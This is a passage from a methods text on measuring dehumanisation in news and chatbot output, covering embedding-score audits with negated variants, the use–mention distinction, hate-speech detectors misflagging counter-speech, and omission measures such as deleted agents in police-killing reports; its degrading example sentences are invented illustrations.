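To separate the effects of meaning and wording, Frias wrote four variants of each original sentence. Two kept its meaning and two reversed it. Of each two, one stayed close to the original wording and the other did not. Before running any encoder, Frias gave the two close variants about the same overlap in wording with the original, and did likewise for the two distant variants. Each of two tasks had ten originals, which makes 80 pairs of an original and a variant. One task was to decide whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other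 whether a rewritten instruction kept its original constraint.

The design gives two AUROC scores for each encoder. The wording score compares variants that are close in wording with variants that are distant, all with the same meaning. The meaning score compares variants that have the same meaning with variants that have the opposite meaning, all equally close in wording.

| Comparison | AUROC across nine configurations |
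|---|---|
| Wording, with meaning held fixed | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Meaning, with wording held fixed | 0.440 to 0.815 |

Encoders differed greatly in how well their similarity scores followed meaning. Some did no better than guessing, but the median was 0.74 on one task and 0.73 on the other. The hardest contrast was between a complete reversal and a paraphrase with equally close wording. The two strongest configurations, from the BGE and mxbai families, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on it.

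The two rows of the table are not on a common scale, because the score for wording depends on how far apart Frias set the close and distant variants. With a narrower gap, the wording score fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. The study is also small, with ten pairs per cell. Most of the individual intervals for meaning include 0.5, and even the best result, 0.90, has a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.00. Picking the top two of nine configurations after seeing the results somewhat inflates their scores. A language model wrote the pairs in the style of short software and clinical instructions, and one person labelled them. The results are a poor guide to which encoder would do best on newspaper reports about a minority.

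Embeddings can represent some information about negation. Several encoders separated reversals from paraphrases once the wording was equally close, and Cao's weights recovered information about negation from existing vectors. But the evidence suggests that cosine similarity usually gives a denial much less weight than a change of wording, by an amount that depends on the encoder. That is enough to make a dehumanisation score unreliable, so each score needs its own check.

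### Auditing a dehumanisation score

The audit should test the exact score the researcher plans to use. If that score is the highest cosine with any of five anchors minus the cosine with a neutral sentence, the audit should score the test sentences the same way. A raw cosine from the same encoder might behave differently.

For each anchor, the researcher writes four variants. For "Lowlanders are vermin", they might be:

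| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | "Lowlanders are truly vermin" | "Those valley people are nothing but rats" |
| Denied | "Lowlanders are not vermin" | "Those valley people are anything but rats" |

Each column is a minimal pair. Both close variants have an overlap of 3/4 with the anchor, and both distant variants have an overlap of 1/9 because "are" is the only word they share with it. In the distant pair, the affirmation contains a negative word, "nothing", and the denial doesn't, so a score that only reacts to negative words will get this pair wrong. Other sets should use other forms of denial, such as "It is a lie that" or "Nobody believes that". Anchors for the mechanistic form need their own variants because a score may work well on one form and badly on the other.

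Someone other than the researcher should write at least some of the sentences, and readers who have not seen the scores should confirm which ones affirm and which deny. Frias tried to repair a cosine threshold by also accounting for overlap. Averaged across the two kinds of sentence, the repaired threshold's success rate was 75% on one set and 53% on a separately written set, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher who tested the repair only on the first set would have thought it worked.

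Role swaps need a separate set of sentences and a separate result. For the anchor "Lowlanders attacked townspeople", two useful pairs are:

| Same roles | Swapped roles |
|---|---|
| "Lowlanders brutally attacked townspeople" | "Townspeople brutally attacked Lowlanders" |
| "Townspeople were attacked by Lowlanders" | "Lowlanders were attacked by townspeople" |

The two sentences in each row contain exactly the same words, so word overlap can't distinguish them. Using both rows exposes a score that depends only on which group comes first, because it will get the active pair right and the passive pair wrong. The test should also compare the swapped active sentence with the accurate passive one. All four models in the study by Denning and colleagues failed this comparison.

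### A worked example

Suppose a researcher writes four sets of variants and gets these scores:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.97 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.71, 0.55 |
| Denied | 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.57, 0.60, 0.64, 0.50 |

To find an AUROC, the researcher compares every affirmation in one cell with every denial in another, counts how often the affirmation scores higher, and divides that count by the number of comparisons. A tie counts as half.

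The natural but misleading test compares the reworded affirmations with the close denials. The highest affirmation score is 0.71 and the lowest denial score is 0.88, so the affirmation scores lower in all 16 comparisons and the AUROC is 0.

When the close affirmations are compared with the same denials, the two at 0.96 and 0.97 each score higher than all four denials, the one at 0.94 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.91 scores higher than two. The affirmation scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. The encoder and the denials haven't changed, so the rise in AUROC from 0 to 0.81 comes entirely from the affirmations' wording.

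In the distant column, the affirmations score higher than the denials in 10 of 16 comparisons, or 0.63. Pooling the two columns gives an AUROC for meaning of 23/32, or 0.72. The AUROC for wording is 1, because every close variant scores higher than every distant one, whether it affirms or denies.

The AUROC of 0 means that a search using this score would list close denials before reworded insults in an archive that contains both. As with co-occurrence counts, a newspaper could raise its score by rejecting the slur. But the result doesn't show that the encoder confuses denial with affirmation, because the two groups of sentences also differ in wording. Reversing the score wouldn't fix it, since sentences about the weather would then rank first.

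The AUROC of 0.81 would support the modest claim that, among near copies of an anchor, the score tends to rank affirmations above denials. That could help someone sort a chatbot's answers if they all follow one template, but it would not justify using a single cut-off for varied text. A cut-off of 0.92 accepts three of the four close affirmations, but it also accepts two of the four close denials and misses every reworded affirmation. A cut-off of 0.55 accepts all the affirmations, but also all the close denials. Frias found the same problem in real encoders, where the best cut-off for close wording differed from the best one for distant wording by 0.11 to 0.56.

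Four sentences per cell are also too few to support even the modest claim. Eight scores can split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and seven of those splits give 13 or more wins, so a score unrelated to meaning would do this well one time in ten. If the true AUROC is 0.80, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 1.00 with ten sentences per cell and 0.71 to 0.89 with fifty. The formula requires independent sentences, but variants of the same anchor are related, so a careful analysis resamples whole sets of variants instead of single sentences.

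An audit on invented sentences also can't show how much wording affects the scores in a real archive. For that, Li and colleagues recommend predicting the score from features such as topic and length, then checking whether adding the score to those features improves a prediction of human labels. A test for vermin language should also include overlap with the anchors as a feature. They tried this method on a score for gratitude in online comments. Although topic alone accounted for 78% of the variation in the score, adding the score to the other features still raised the AUROC for predicting people's labels from 0.966 to 0.983, so the score contained a little information of its own. If a vermin score adds nothing in this test, counting the anchor's words would have worked just as well.

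## How to tell endorsement from quotation, condemnation and reports of harm

"Lowlanders are vermin" applies a degrading description to Lowlanders, while "The senator called Lowlanders vermin, and was wrong" repeats the description to reject it. Both raise a word-association score, so anyone who wants to know what a newspaper or a chatbot endorses has to check what kind of sentence produced the score.

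### Using a description and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "Dan said 'bananas'" mentions it to report what Dan said. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues apply the distinction to counter-speech, replies that challenge hateful or false statements. They treat a description as mentioned when the writer attributes it to someone else or comments on the words themselves.

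Mentioning a description doesn't settle whether the writer agrees with it, so use and stance need separate labels.

| Sentence | "Vermin" is | The writer |
|---|---|---|
| "Lowlanders are vermin" | used | endorses it |
| "Lowlanders are not vermin" | used | rejects it |
| "The senator called Lowlanders vermin" | mentioned | takes no side |
| "The senator called Lowlanders vermin, and was wrong" | mentioned | rejects it |
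| "The senator was right to call Lowlanders vermin" | mentioned | endorses it |
| "A mob beat a Lowlander to death" | absent | reports a harm |

The last sentence contains no degrading description, but its words for violence still lower the group's score for pleasantness.

Real counter-speech tends to repeat what it opposes. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a rebuttal, Gligorić and colleagues found that the longest run of shared words averaged 3.44. Searching for quotation marks misses some of these repetitions, because people often leave the marks out online.

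### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The best-documented case is the study by Mendelsohn and colleagues, who introduced the vermin and disgust measures. They examined how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from January 1986 to December 2015. After leaving out sections such as arts and theatre, they had 93,977 paragraphs that contained an LGBTQ label. The yearly count ranged from 1,144 in 1986 to 5,924 in 2012.

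They used the whole newspaper for the measures based on word vectors. To make the years more comparable, they trained word2vec on all thirty years and started each year's training from the resulting model. The published curves average ten models per year. For comparison, they tracked "American", which, like "gay", can be a noun or an adjective. They didn't use "straight" or "heterosexual" because those words appeared only in discussions of LGBTQ people.

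"American" was further from both the vermin words and the disgust words than any LGBTQ label was, and "homosexual" was closer to both than "gay". The two labels also changed differently over the thirty years:

| Measure | "gay" | "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to vermin words | fell | no significant change |
| Closeness to moral disgust words | fell | no significant change overall, but rose after 2000 |
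| Pleasantness of the 500 nearest words | rose | fell slightly |
| Dominance (power) of the 500 nearest words | rose | no significant change overall, but fell in the last 15 years |
| Share of verbs that give the group high agency | fell | fell faster |

By 2015 the words nearest to "gay" included "marriage", "couples" and "equality", while those nearest to "homosexual" included "bestiality", "pedophilia" and "abhorrent". Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the newspaper's descriptions of LGBTQ people became more humanising overall, while "homosexual" came to signal dehumanising attitudes.

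Mendelsohn and colleagues cite outside evidence for treating the two labels differently, a 2012 survey experiment in which people supported "homosexual rights" less than "gay and lesbian rights". But the newspaper's style rules make the trend harder to interpret. By 2013 the *Times* allowed "homosexual" only in references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and in quotations and paraphrases. In 2014 the word appeared in 208 paragraphs, against 3,669 for "gay". Rules like these remove the word from ordinary reporting but leave it in quotations, including those from opponents of gay rights. The word's score could therefore worsen because journalists had become more careful. Its growing rarity may also have moved it closer to other rare words in the embedding, the distortion that van Loon and colleagues found with names.

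The two measures of agency show opposite trends for "gay", so a researcher who used only one would have reported either a clear rise or a clear fall. With the verb lexicon, the share of high-agency verbs fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year. It also fell for "American", so part of the drop may reflect a general change in the newspaper's prose. The other measure, the average dominance of the nearest words, rose as "gay" drew close to words like "activist" and "advocacy". But dominance means power over others, which is different from agency, or control over oneself. "Homosexual" had its most dominant neighbours in 1993, when the country was debating whether gay people could serve openly in the armed forces. Those neighbours included "troops", "military" and "enforce", so the power was mostly the army's.

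### What the coverage was about

Mendelsohn and colleagues also read many of the paragraphs behind their scores. They found no *Times* writer who directly compared LGBTQ people to vermin. Only three paragraphs explicitly mentioned the comparison, all to criticise it. One, from 2004, quotes a demand that the Philadelphia Eagles discipline a player for likening gay men to vermin.

Three paragraphs in thirty years can hardly account for the vermin trend. The score must mostly reflect other words that appear near both the group labels and the names of pests, and the study doesn't identify them. Words for disease are one possibility. The association between LGBTQ labels and moral disgust weakened quickly in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Mendelsohn and colleagues, whose disgust list contains many words for disease, think this was probably because the newspaper was writing less about AIDS. Articles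 about rats and fleas also mention disease, so AIDS coverage might have affected the vermin score too.

Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine*, removed disease words from their disgust list for a similar reason. They applied the vermin and disgust measures to Slovene news from 2015–16 and 2022–23, and the Covid-19 pandemic fell between the two periods. *A linguistic analysis of dehumanization toward substance use across three decades* (2023) reuses the framework on news about drugs, where disease words would be hard to remove because illness is part of the subject.

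Reports of violence had an even clearer effect. In October 1998 two men beat Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming, and left him to die. In 1999, when one of the killers went on trial, the words nearest to "gay" were among the least pleasant of the whole period and included "wyoming", "homicidal" and "hatred". The least pleasant year after that was 2014, when the newspaper covered anti-gay laws and attacks in Uganda and Russia. The nearest words that year included "Ugandan" and "Mugisha", the name of a Ugandan campaigner for gay rights. The newspaper would have scored better if it had ignored the murder and the laws.

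Scores can also improve for the wrong reason. The 1993 military debate gave "homosexual" unusually pleasant neighbours, such as "pledge", "readiness" and "inclusion", although many of the articles were about whether to keep gay people out. A 2003 paragraph reporting that only two of the seven people present clearly supported gay marriage was among the most positive in the collection, because "supported" and "marriage" are pleasant words.

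A researcher who finds a jump in a group's yearly score can look for the cause by listing the words that are close to the group's name only in that year and reading the articles that contain them. If those articles concern one event, the researcher can remove them, retrain the vectors and see whether the jump remains. This shows how much of the score depends on the event, but not whether the coverage was fair. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite Ott and Aoki's argument that journalists dwelt on the gruesome details of Matthew Shepard's death in a way that dehumanised him further. Testing that argument requires reading the articles, since a sympathetic report and a voyeuristic one may use much the same words.

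### Whose views the human raters found

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested their four vector measures by scoring each paragraph and having people read those with extreme scores. For vermin and disgust, the score was the cosine between the average of the paragraph's word vectors and the concept's vector. They sorted the paragraphs by whose view was most prominent: the author's, that of someone quoted, or that of someone only mentioned. For each measure, they took the 20 most and 20 least dehumanising paragraphs from each group, 120 in total.

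Three online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale. For the vermin measure, they judged how far the author, or the person quoted or mentioned, considered gay people vermin-like. Ratings for pleasantness, disgust and vermin differed significantly between the two extremes in the expected direction (p < 0.0001 for each). The dominance ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.19), which is another reason to distrust the rising trend in that measure.

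The gap between the extremes was largest when workers judged the attitudes of people mentioned in the text, smaller for people quoted, and smallest for the author. So the measures do respond to dehumanising attitudes, but most strongly to those the newspaper was describing in other people. One paragraph that scored high for disgust described a speech in which a Ms. Fisher rebuked members of her party for treating AIDS as a punishment for immoral behaviour. Workers were asked about her party's attitude. A search for disgust would return this paragraph, and someone who didn't read it might attribute the disgust to Fisher or the newspaper.

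The evaluation covers only extreme scores, so it gives little idea of what a middling score means. It also tests scores for paragraphs, whereas the yearly trends come from the vectors of the labels. The ratings support the choice of word lists, but they don't confirm that the newspaper's attitudes changed as the curves suggest.

### Whether a condemnation can still do harm

Mendelsohn and colleagues respond to the criticism that their scores confuse reporting with endorsement. They argue that if a newspaper mentions a group mostly in connection with murder, disease and insults, readers may come to associate the group with those things, however sympathetic the journalists are. On this view, a score that ignores stance still measures something that matters.

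The reply depends on how much harm a rejected insult does compared with a sincere one. Let U be the number of passages that use a degrading description and M the number that mention it only to reject it. If each rejection does a fraction k of the harm of a use, then

total harm = U + kM

A co-occurrence count gives a rejection of an insult the same weight as the insult itself. If k is the harm a rejection does relative to an insult, the count sets k at 1. Suppose one newspaper prints 10 insults and 90 rejections, and another prints 60 insults and 10 rejections. The first has the higher count, 100 against 70. But if k is 0.3, the first does less harm, 37 against 63. The first does more harm only if k is above 0.625.

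Experiments on slurs give some idea of k. In *Slurs and Negation* (2016), slurs stayed offensive in questions and conditionals, became less offensive in indirect reports, and lost almost all their offensiveness in negated sentences. *How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) also found that indirect reports made slurs and insults less offensive, but not harmless. *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of reporting Italian slurs and insults, with and without quotation marks, and found that each reduced the offence without removing it. Slurs, but not other insults, sounded worse in indirect speech than in direct quotation. The researchers suggest that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the slur.

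These results put k between 0 and 1, and close to 0 for a plain denial. But they are about how offensive a sentence sounds, and the reply is about what readers come to think of the group after years of such sentences. "Vermin" is also an ordinary word used as an insult, so the findings on insults apply to it more closely.

*Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate* (2022) cites research in which exposure to hate speech, with no rebuttal, made prejudice seem normal and increased bias against the targets. In Enock and Over's experiment, readers saw the animal words presented as voters' remarks and still thought worse of the party's members, so attributing an insult to someone else doesn't make it harmless. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (2025) reports that replies of this kind reduce hate speech on social media, but that doesn't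 settle whether a reply should repeat the abusive words.

The reply therefore has some merit, but it doesn't justify counting a rejection as equal to an insult. Reporting U and M separately is better because readers can then apply their own estimate of k. When only a combined score is available, it is accurate to call it "exposure to the association" but not "dehumanising attitudes".

### Refusals, rebuttals and summaries by a language model

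The same confusion can distort a test of a chatbot. Suppose researchers send it requests, some of them hateful, about Lowlanders and compare each answer with the anchor "Lowlanders are vermin". The table shows the lexical overlap between five possible answers and the anchor, measured as before.

| Answer | Type | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Lowlanders are people, not vermin" | rebuttal | 0.60 |
| "The senator said that Lowlanders are vermin" | summary of a speech | 0.43 |
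| "I will not describe Lowlanders as vermin" | refusal that repeats the request | 0.25 |
| "Those valley people are nothing but rats" | compliance | 0.11 |
| "I can't help with that" | short refusal | 0 |

Only the compliant answer degrades anyone in the model's own voice, but the rebuttal, the summary and one of the refusals all overlap more with the anchor than it does. Cosine similarity is a different measure from word overlap, but many encoders follow wording closely enough to rank the responses in a similar order.

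This can reverse a comparison between models. Imagine that one model refuses every hateful request but repeats it in the refusal, so its average overlap is 0.25. Another complies with one request in ten, in new wording, and briefly refuses the rest, so its average is about 0.01. Only the second model wrote insults, but its lower average makes it look far safer.

Researchers can avoid the worst errors by scoring only the answer, without the prompt, and by sorting answers into refusals, rebuttals, summaries and compliance before averaging the scores. Summaries need a further check because the model may leave out who made a claim. If a user asks for a summary of the senator's speech and the model writes "Lowlanders are vermin and must leave the city" without "the senator said", the claim becomes the model's own assertion, and a similarity score does not clearly show the change. If there are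 too many answers to read, researchers can sort a random sample, provided it includes low-scoring answers, where reworded insults are most likely to be.

### Detectors that mistake counter-speech for abuse

Even detectors trained to recognise hate speech often react to the same words. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the automatic filter on the streaming platform Twitch, which let through up to 94% of hateful messages on some datasets. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, AutoMod removed all of them. A filter that depends so heavily on slurs is likely to remove a rebuttal that quotes one.

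Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and examined a sample of 928 false alarms by hand. Counter-speech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's false alarms. Much larger shares often came from factual descriptions, or from neutral sentences that merely named a group such as gay people or Muslims. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how likely a service is to flag a given piece of counter-speech.

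Gligorić and colleagues had tested earlier systems and found that GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of rebuttals as hate speech. Perspective, a Google moderation tool, did so for 20%, based on its toxicity score. GPT-4 mislabelled 28.6% of rebuttals with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Quotation marks help people see that a writer is keeping their distance from a slur, but they may go with more false alarms, perhaps because verbatim quotations contain harsher language.

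GPT-4 mistook fewer rebuttals for hate speech when its prompt included a definition of use and mention, worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. False alarms on rebuttals fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%.

Paired sentences show more precisely what a detector has learned. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 163 minimal pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of them, one sentence directs a slur at a woman and the other condemns the same slur. A detector passes a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. A detector that flags every slur gets half of these sentences right but passes no pairs.

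Yadav and Bhardwaj trained five simple classifiers. The best one on the full test recognized only 68% of the counter-speech as non-abusive. When they masked the slurs and tested only the 72 pairs, the best classifier recognized all the counter-speech but missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences. A language model scored 100%, but it had helped to create the test, so that score is an upper limit. The paper's example of abuse translates as "She was called [slur]", which could equally be a neutral report. A researcher who builds pairs about Lowlanders should therefore label neutral reports separately.

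Newer models still do poorly on ordinary posts, where hate speech is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1, given no examples, caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging very many harmless ones. Most false alarms from the best conventional detectors were rude tweets that attacked no protected group, but some were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate.

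The scores were still useful for deciding what to read first. About half the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so roughly one tweet in 22 there was hateful, compared with one in 345 (0.29%) overall. A dehumanisation score could serve the same purpose in a newspaper archive, as long as a person then reads each passage and decides who is speaking and whether the writer agrees.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to tell whether a slur is abusive. Members of a group may reclaim a slur, using it among themselves with pride or affection. They are using the word, not quoting it, and the same words from an outsider could be abuse. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight older AI systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 300 posts containing slurs. Members of the relevant communities had labelled the posts, assuming that the author was one of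 them. None of the systems agreed reliably with the communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Definitions may have helped more with counter-speech because a rebuttal usually contains words that signal disagreement, whereas readers may need to know who wrote a slur to recognise it as reclaimed.

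## How to measure what a text leaves out

A writer can also dehumanise people without writing anything degrading about them. Sentence (f), "Lowlanders were removed", leaves out who removed them, why, and how they felt. None of its words would raise a vermin score, and a slur filter would let it through.

Omission is harder to measure than denial. A writer who denies that Lowlanders are vermin usually adds a word such as "not", and a good enough method can find that word and work out what it applies to, but a writer who leaves out the soldiers adds no word to count or represent as a vector. One reporter might write (f) because nobody knew who removed the Lowlanders, and another might write it to protect the soldiers. Any score computed from the sentence alone would be the same in both cases. To find the omission, a researcher has to compare the text with what the same writer says about another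 group, a source document that contains the missing fact, or a rate that there is some independent reason to expect.

Van Leeuwen notes in *The representation of social actors* that some exclusions leave no trace in a text. Texts about schooling written for teachers left out fathers completely. The omission became noticeable only in comparison with children's stories, many of which included fathers, even if only at breakfast before the first day of school.

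Entman (1993), in *Framing*, argues that a frame promotes a particular view of a problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy, and that what it leaves out may guide readers as much as what it includes. He cites an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers have to work out the number of deaths from the first and the number saved from the second. Entman also describes the US debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which the news presented a choice between war soon and sanctions first, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Counting the words for and against war would not have revealed the missing option.

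### What writers withhold

Linguists have studied the deleted agent more than any other omission. A writer can delete the agent with a passive, such as (f), or with a nominalisation, which turns the verb into a noun, as in "the removal of Lowlanders". Van Leeuwen distinguishes suppression, where the agent appears nowhere in the text, from backgrounding, where the agent appears elsewhere and the reader can make a fair guess at who acted. If the sentence before (f) is "Soldiers entered the valley at dawn", the soldiers are backgrounded rather than suppressed.

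Grammar is an imperfect guide to what a text leaves out. One sentence in the newspaper article that van Leeuwen analyses says that people of Asian descent "received a sudden cold-shoulder from neighbours". The verb is active, but its subject is the people who suffered the action. A program that searched only for passives would miss cases like this, and it would wrongly count "Lowlanders were delighted", which has no agent to delete.

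Writers can also reduce people to numbers, which van Leeuwen calls aggregation. On the same day in Sydney, a middle-class newspaper reported that over 500 Australians drown each year, while a working-class one told the story of one two-year-old, giving his name and quoting his mother. Neither report dehumanises anyone, but if a newspaper always wrote about Lowlanders in the first way and townspeople in the second, it would name and quote only the townspeople.

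Naming people may affect which emotions readers attribute to them. Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000), in *The emotional side of prejudice*, proposed that people associate typically human emotions with their own group and may deny them to other groups. These "secondary" emotions include love, hope, contempt and resentment. *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanization* (2004) contrasts them with "primary" emotions that animals share, such as joy, surprise, fear and anger. According to *Emotional prejudice, essentialism, and nationalism* (2003), the effect disappears when readers see the outsider as enough of an individual, for instance because they know the person's full name.

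Those examples also make a reasonable starting list for counting, because each set mixes pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Bunce and colleagues found that in most such studies, a shortage of secondary emotions might reflect only dislike of the group. Mixing the emotions guards against this problem.

### Deleted agents in reports of police killings

In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) measured on a large scale how often news reports left out who acted, then tested how this affected readers. They compared how US television news from 2013 to 2019 described killings by police and by civilians. They took the active sentence "A police officer killed a man" as their baseline and looked for four ways of obscuring who did what.

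| Form | Example | Police killings | Civilian killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | "A man was killed by a police officer" | 22% | 17% |
| No agent | "A man was killed" | 16% | 15% |
| Nominalisation | "officer-involved shooting" | 4% | 3% |
| Intransitive verb | "A man died" | 12% | 11% |
| Any of the four | | 36% | 29% |

The percentages are shares of 466,636 sentences about 5,759 killings by police and 7,943 by civilians. A sentence can have more than one of the forms, so the rows don't add up to the total. Language models related to BERT identified which words referred to the same person and who killed whom.

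The choice of comparison was the most important part of the design. Reporters often don't know who committed a civilian killing, so they have no agent to leave out. The researchers therefore kept only stories that named a suspect. This could have biased the comparison the other way if suspects' names tended to be the subjects of active sentences, but the result barely changed when the researchers dropped every sentence that named a suspect.

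After adjusting for the victim's age, sex and race and for the television station, the gap was 7 percentage points across all sentences and 12 points in the first sentence of a story. It was 13 points when the victim had no reported weapon and 6 points when there was one. The researchers also had six police departments' official statements about shootings. Departments whose statements obscured the agent more tended to get coverage that did too, so reporters may have been repeating police wording. These counts can show that the agent is missing more often, but not that a journalist meant to protect anyone.

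To test whether the wording matters, the researchers gave 2,402 people one of four versions of a story about a real police killing. Versions with no explicit agent lowered the share who held the officer morally responsible by 9 points. They also lowered support for departmental penalties by 7% and for legal penalties by 8%. The passive version that named the officer made no significant difference. At the end, participants retold the story, and the researchers coded about half of the retellings.

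| Opening sentence | Said police shot or killed the man | Used the active voice |
|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 59% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% |

Nearly all readers of the third version understood that the police had killed the man. Moreno-Medina and colleagues infer that this version affected readers' judgements through how they responded to that fact, not because they missed it. Only the wording "died" left a sizeable group unaware that the police had killed him. People also passed on the grammar they had read, which could matter if a model's summary becomes the source for the next writer.

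The headline figure of 36% against 29% looks less alarming when the two halves of the study are read together. Most of that gap comes from passives, and a passive that named the officer had no clear effect on readers. Sentences with no explicit agent did have an effect, but the adjusted gap for them was 3 points overall and 7 in first sentences. The study also counted each sentence separately, so a story that named the officer in its next sentence still counted as obscuring the agent. The experiment measured how much readers blamed the officer, not whether they thought of the dead man as less human.

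### Missing minds in Nazi propaganda

Mental states are easier to count than agents because a researcher can list the words for them. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) used a list of 326 words, divided into those for agency, such as "plan" and "think", and those for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy". They applied it to passages about Jews in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda, in English translation, from November 1927 to April 1945. If dehumanisation helps cause mass violence by removing moral concern, these words should become rarer before the killing starts. Critics like Over would expect no steady decline, since propagandists described Jews as having malevolent minds.

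The researchers dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941. As a control, they took passages on other subjects from the same documents.

| Measure | Passages about Jews | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Experience words, monthly trend before July 1941 | -0.004 | +0.01 |
| Agency words, monthly trend before July 1941 | no significant trend | +0.01 |
| Agency words, jump in July 1941 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
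| Agency words, change in monthly trend afterwards | +0.01 (p = 0.064) | -0.02 |

The first row is the best evidence that the propagandists withheld something. Words for feeling became rarer in passages about Jews but more common in the rest of the same documents, and the 95% intervals for the two trends don't overlap. Words for negative emotion showed no trend over the same period, so a generally harsher tone doesn't explain the decline. The decline was small, though. If the figures are percentages of all words, as is usual for this software, it was six or seven words in a thousand over nearly fourteen years.

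Landry and colleagues also report that agency words increased after July 1941, and suggest that propagandists had begun to portray Jews as demons, clever but morally subhuman. But agency words jumped by almost the same amount in the control passages, so the jump may have had nothing to do with Jews. The later difference in trend is more specific, but it falls just short of significance in the passages about Jews. Which words changed is more informative than the totals. "Plans", "evil", "hatred" and "sadistic" became more common, and "honor" and "concerned" became rarer. A researcher who assumed that more mental-state words meant a more humane portrayal would have recorded an improvement during the genocide.

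The data are also limited. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, with too little in 81% of months before July 1941 and 44% after. One person selected all the passages. A word count also doesn't record whose mind a word describes, so "Jews hurt Germans" adds an experience word even though it attributes no feeling to Jews. Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive.

### What an association score can register

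An association test can detect this kind of omission if the researcher lists the missing words in advance and the text uses them more often for another group. A WEAT could compare Lowlander surnames with townspeople's surnames, using secondary emotions as attribute set A and primary emotions as set B. A negative d would mean that the Lowlander names are more strongly associated with primary emotions, relative to secondary ones, than the townspeople's names are. The usual checks for rare names and short lists still apply.

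One common setting throws part of this evidence away. Many programs replace PMI with positive PMI, which turns every negative value into zero:

PPMI(w, c) = max(PMI(w, c), 0)

There are practical reasons for replacing negative PMI values with zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a pair that never co-occurs has no usable PMI, and slightly negative values are hard to estimate from a small archive. But a negative PMI means that two words co-occur less often than chance predicts, which is how an omission appears in a table of counts. Suppose chance predicts that "hope" will appear ten times near "Lowlanders" and ten times near "townspeople", but it appears twice near "Lowlanders" and ten times near "townspeople". The PMI is negative for the first pair and zero for the second, so replacing negative values with zero would give both pairs the same score.

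| Co-occurrences with "hope" | PMI in bits | Gap in PMI | Gap in positive PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowlanders 2, townspeople 10 | -2.32 and 0 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Lowlanders 2, townspeople 20 | -2.32 and 1 | 3.32 | 1 |

In the first row, hope is paired with the townspeople five times as often as with the Lowlanders, but positive PMI is the same for both groups. In the second row, the ratio is ten to one, and positive PMI shows less than a third of the gap. GloVe has a related limitation because it skips word pairs that never co-occur.

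To measure what a text leaves out, it is better to compare the raw count of a word pair with the count expected by chance. If words occurred independently, a pair with an expected count of 10 would be absent from only about one in 22,000 archives, so its absence would be striking. A pair with an expected count of 1 would be absent more than a third of the time. Real words cluster, so zero counts are more common than these figures suggest.

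None of these scores can detect a deleted agent. If an archive contained a thousand copies of "Soldiers removed Lowlanders" and each were replaced with (f), "Lowlanders" would still appear with "removed" a thousand times. The only trace would be that "soldiers" no longer appeared with either word, which would also be true if soldiers had nothing to do with the removals. If anything, the scores would make soldiers look less involved. A researcher also could not list the missing words in advance, because the reports share only an empty grammatical slot, and the missing agent might be soldiers in one, a court in another and a mining company in a third.

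Sentence similarity doesn't help much either, even when the complete source is available. With averaged word vectors, deleting one word from a long sentence changes the cosine similarity as little as adding "not" does, and deleting "soldiers" may change it no more than deleting "yesterday". A transformer might weight the two words differently, but a high similarity score isn't evidence that a summary kept the agent.

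### A procedure for counting omissions

Direct counting works for deleted agents as well as missing words. It takes four steps.

1. Fix the comparison before looking at the texts. For a language model, the cleanest comparison uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the group's name.
2. List what the writer could have said. For a newspaper, this means facts that the reporter knew or could easily have found out, and for a summary, facts in the source. A model that invents a profile could have supplied anything, so there the list can come from theory or from the other group's texts.
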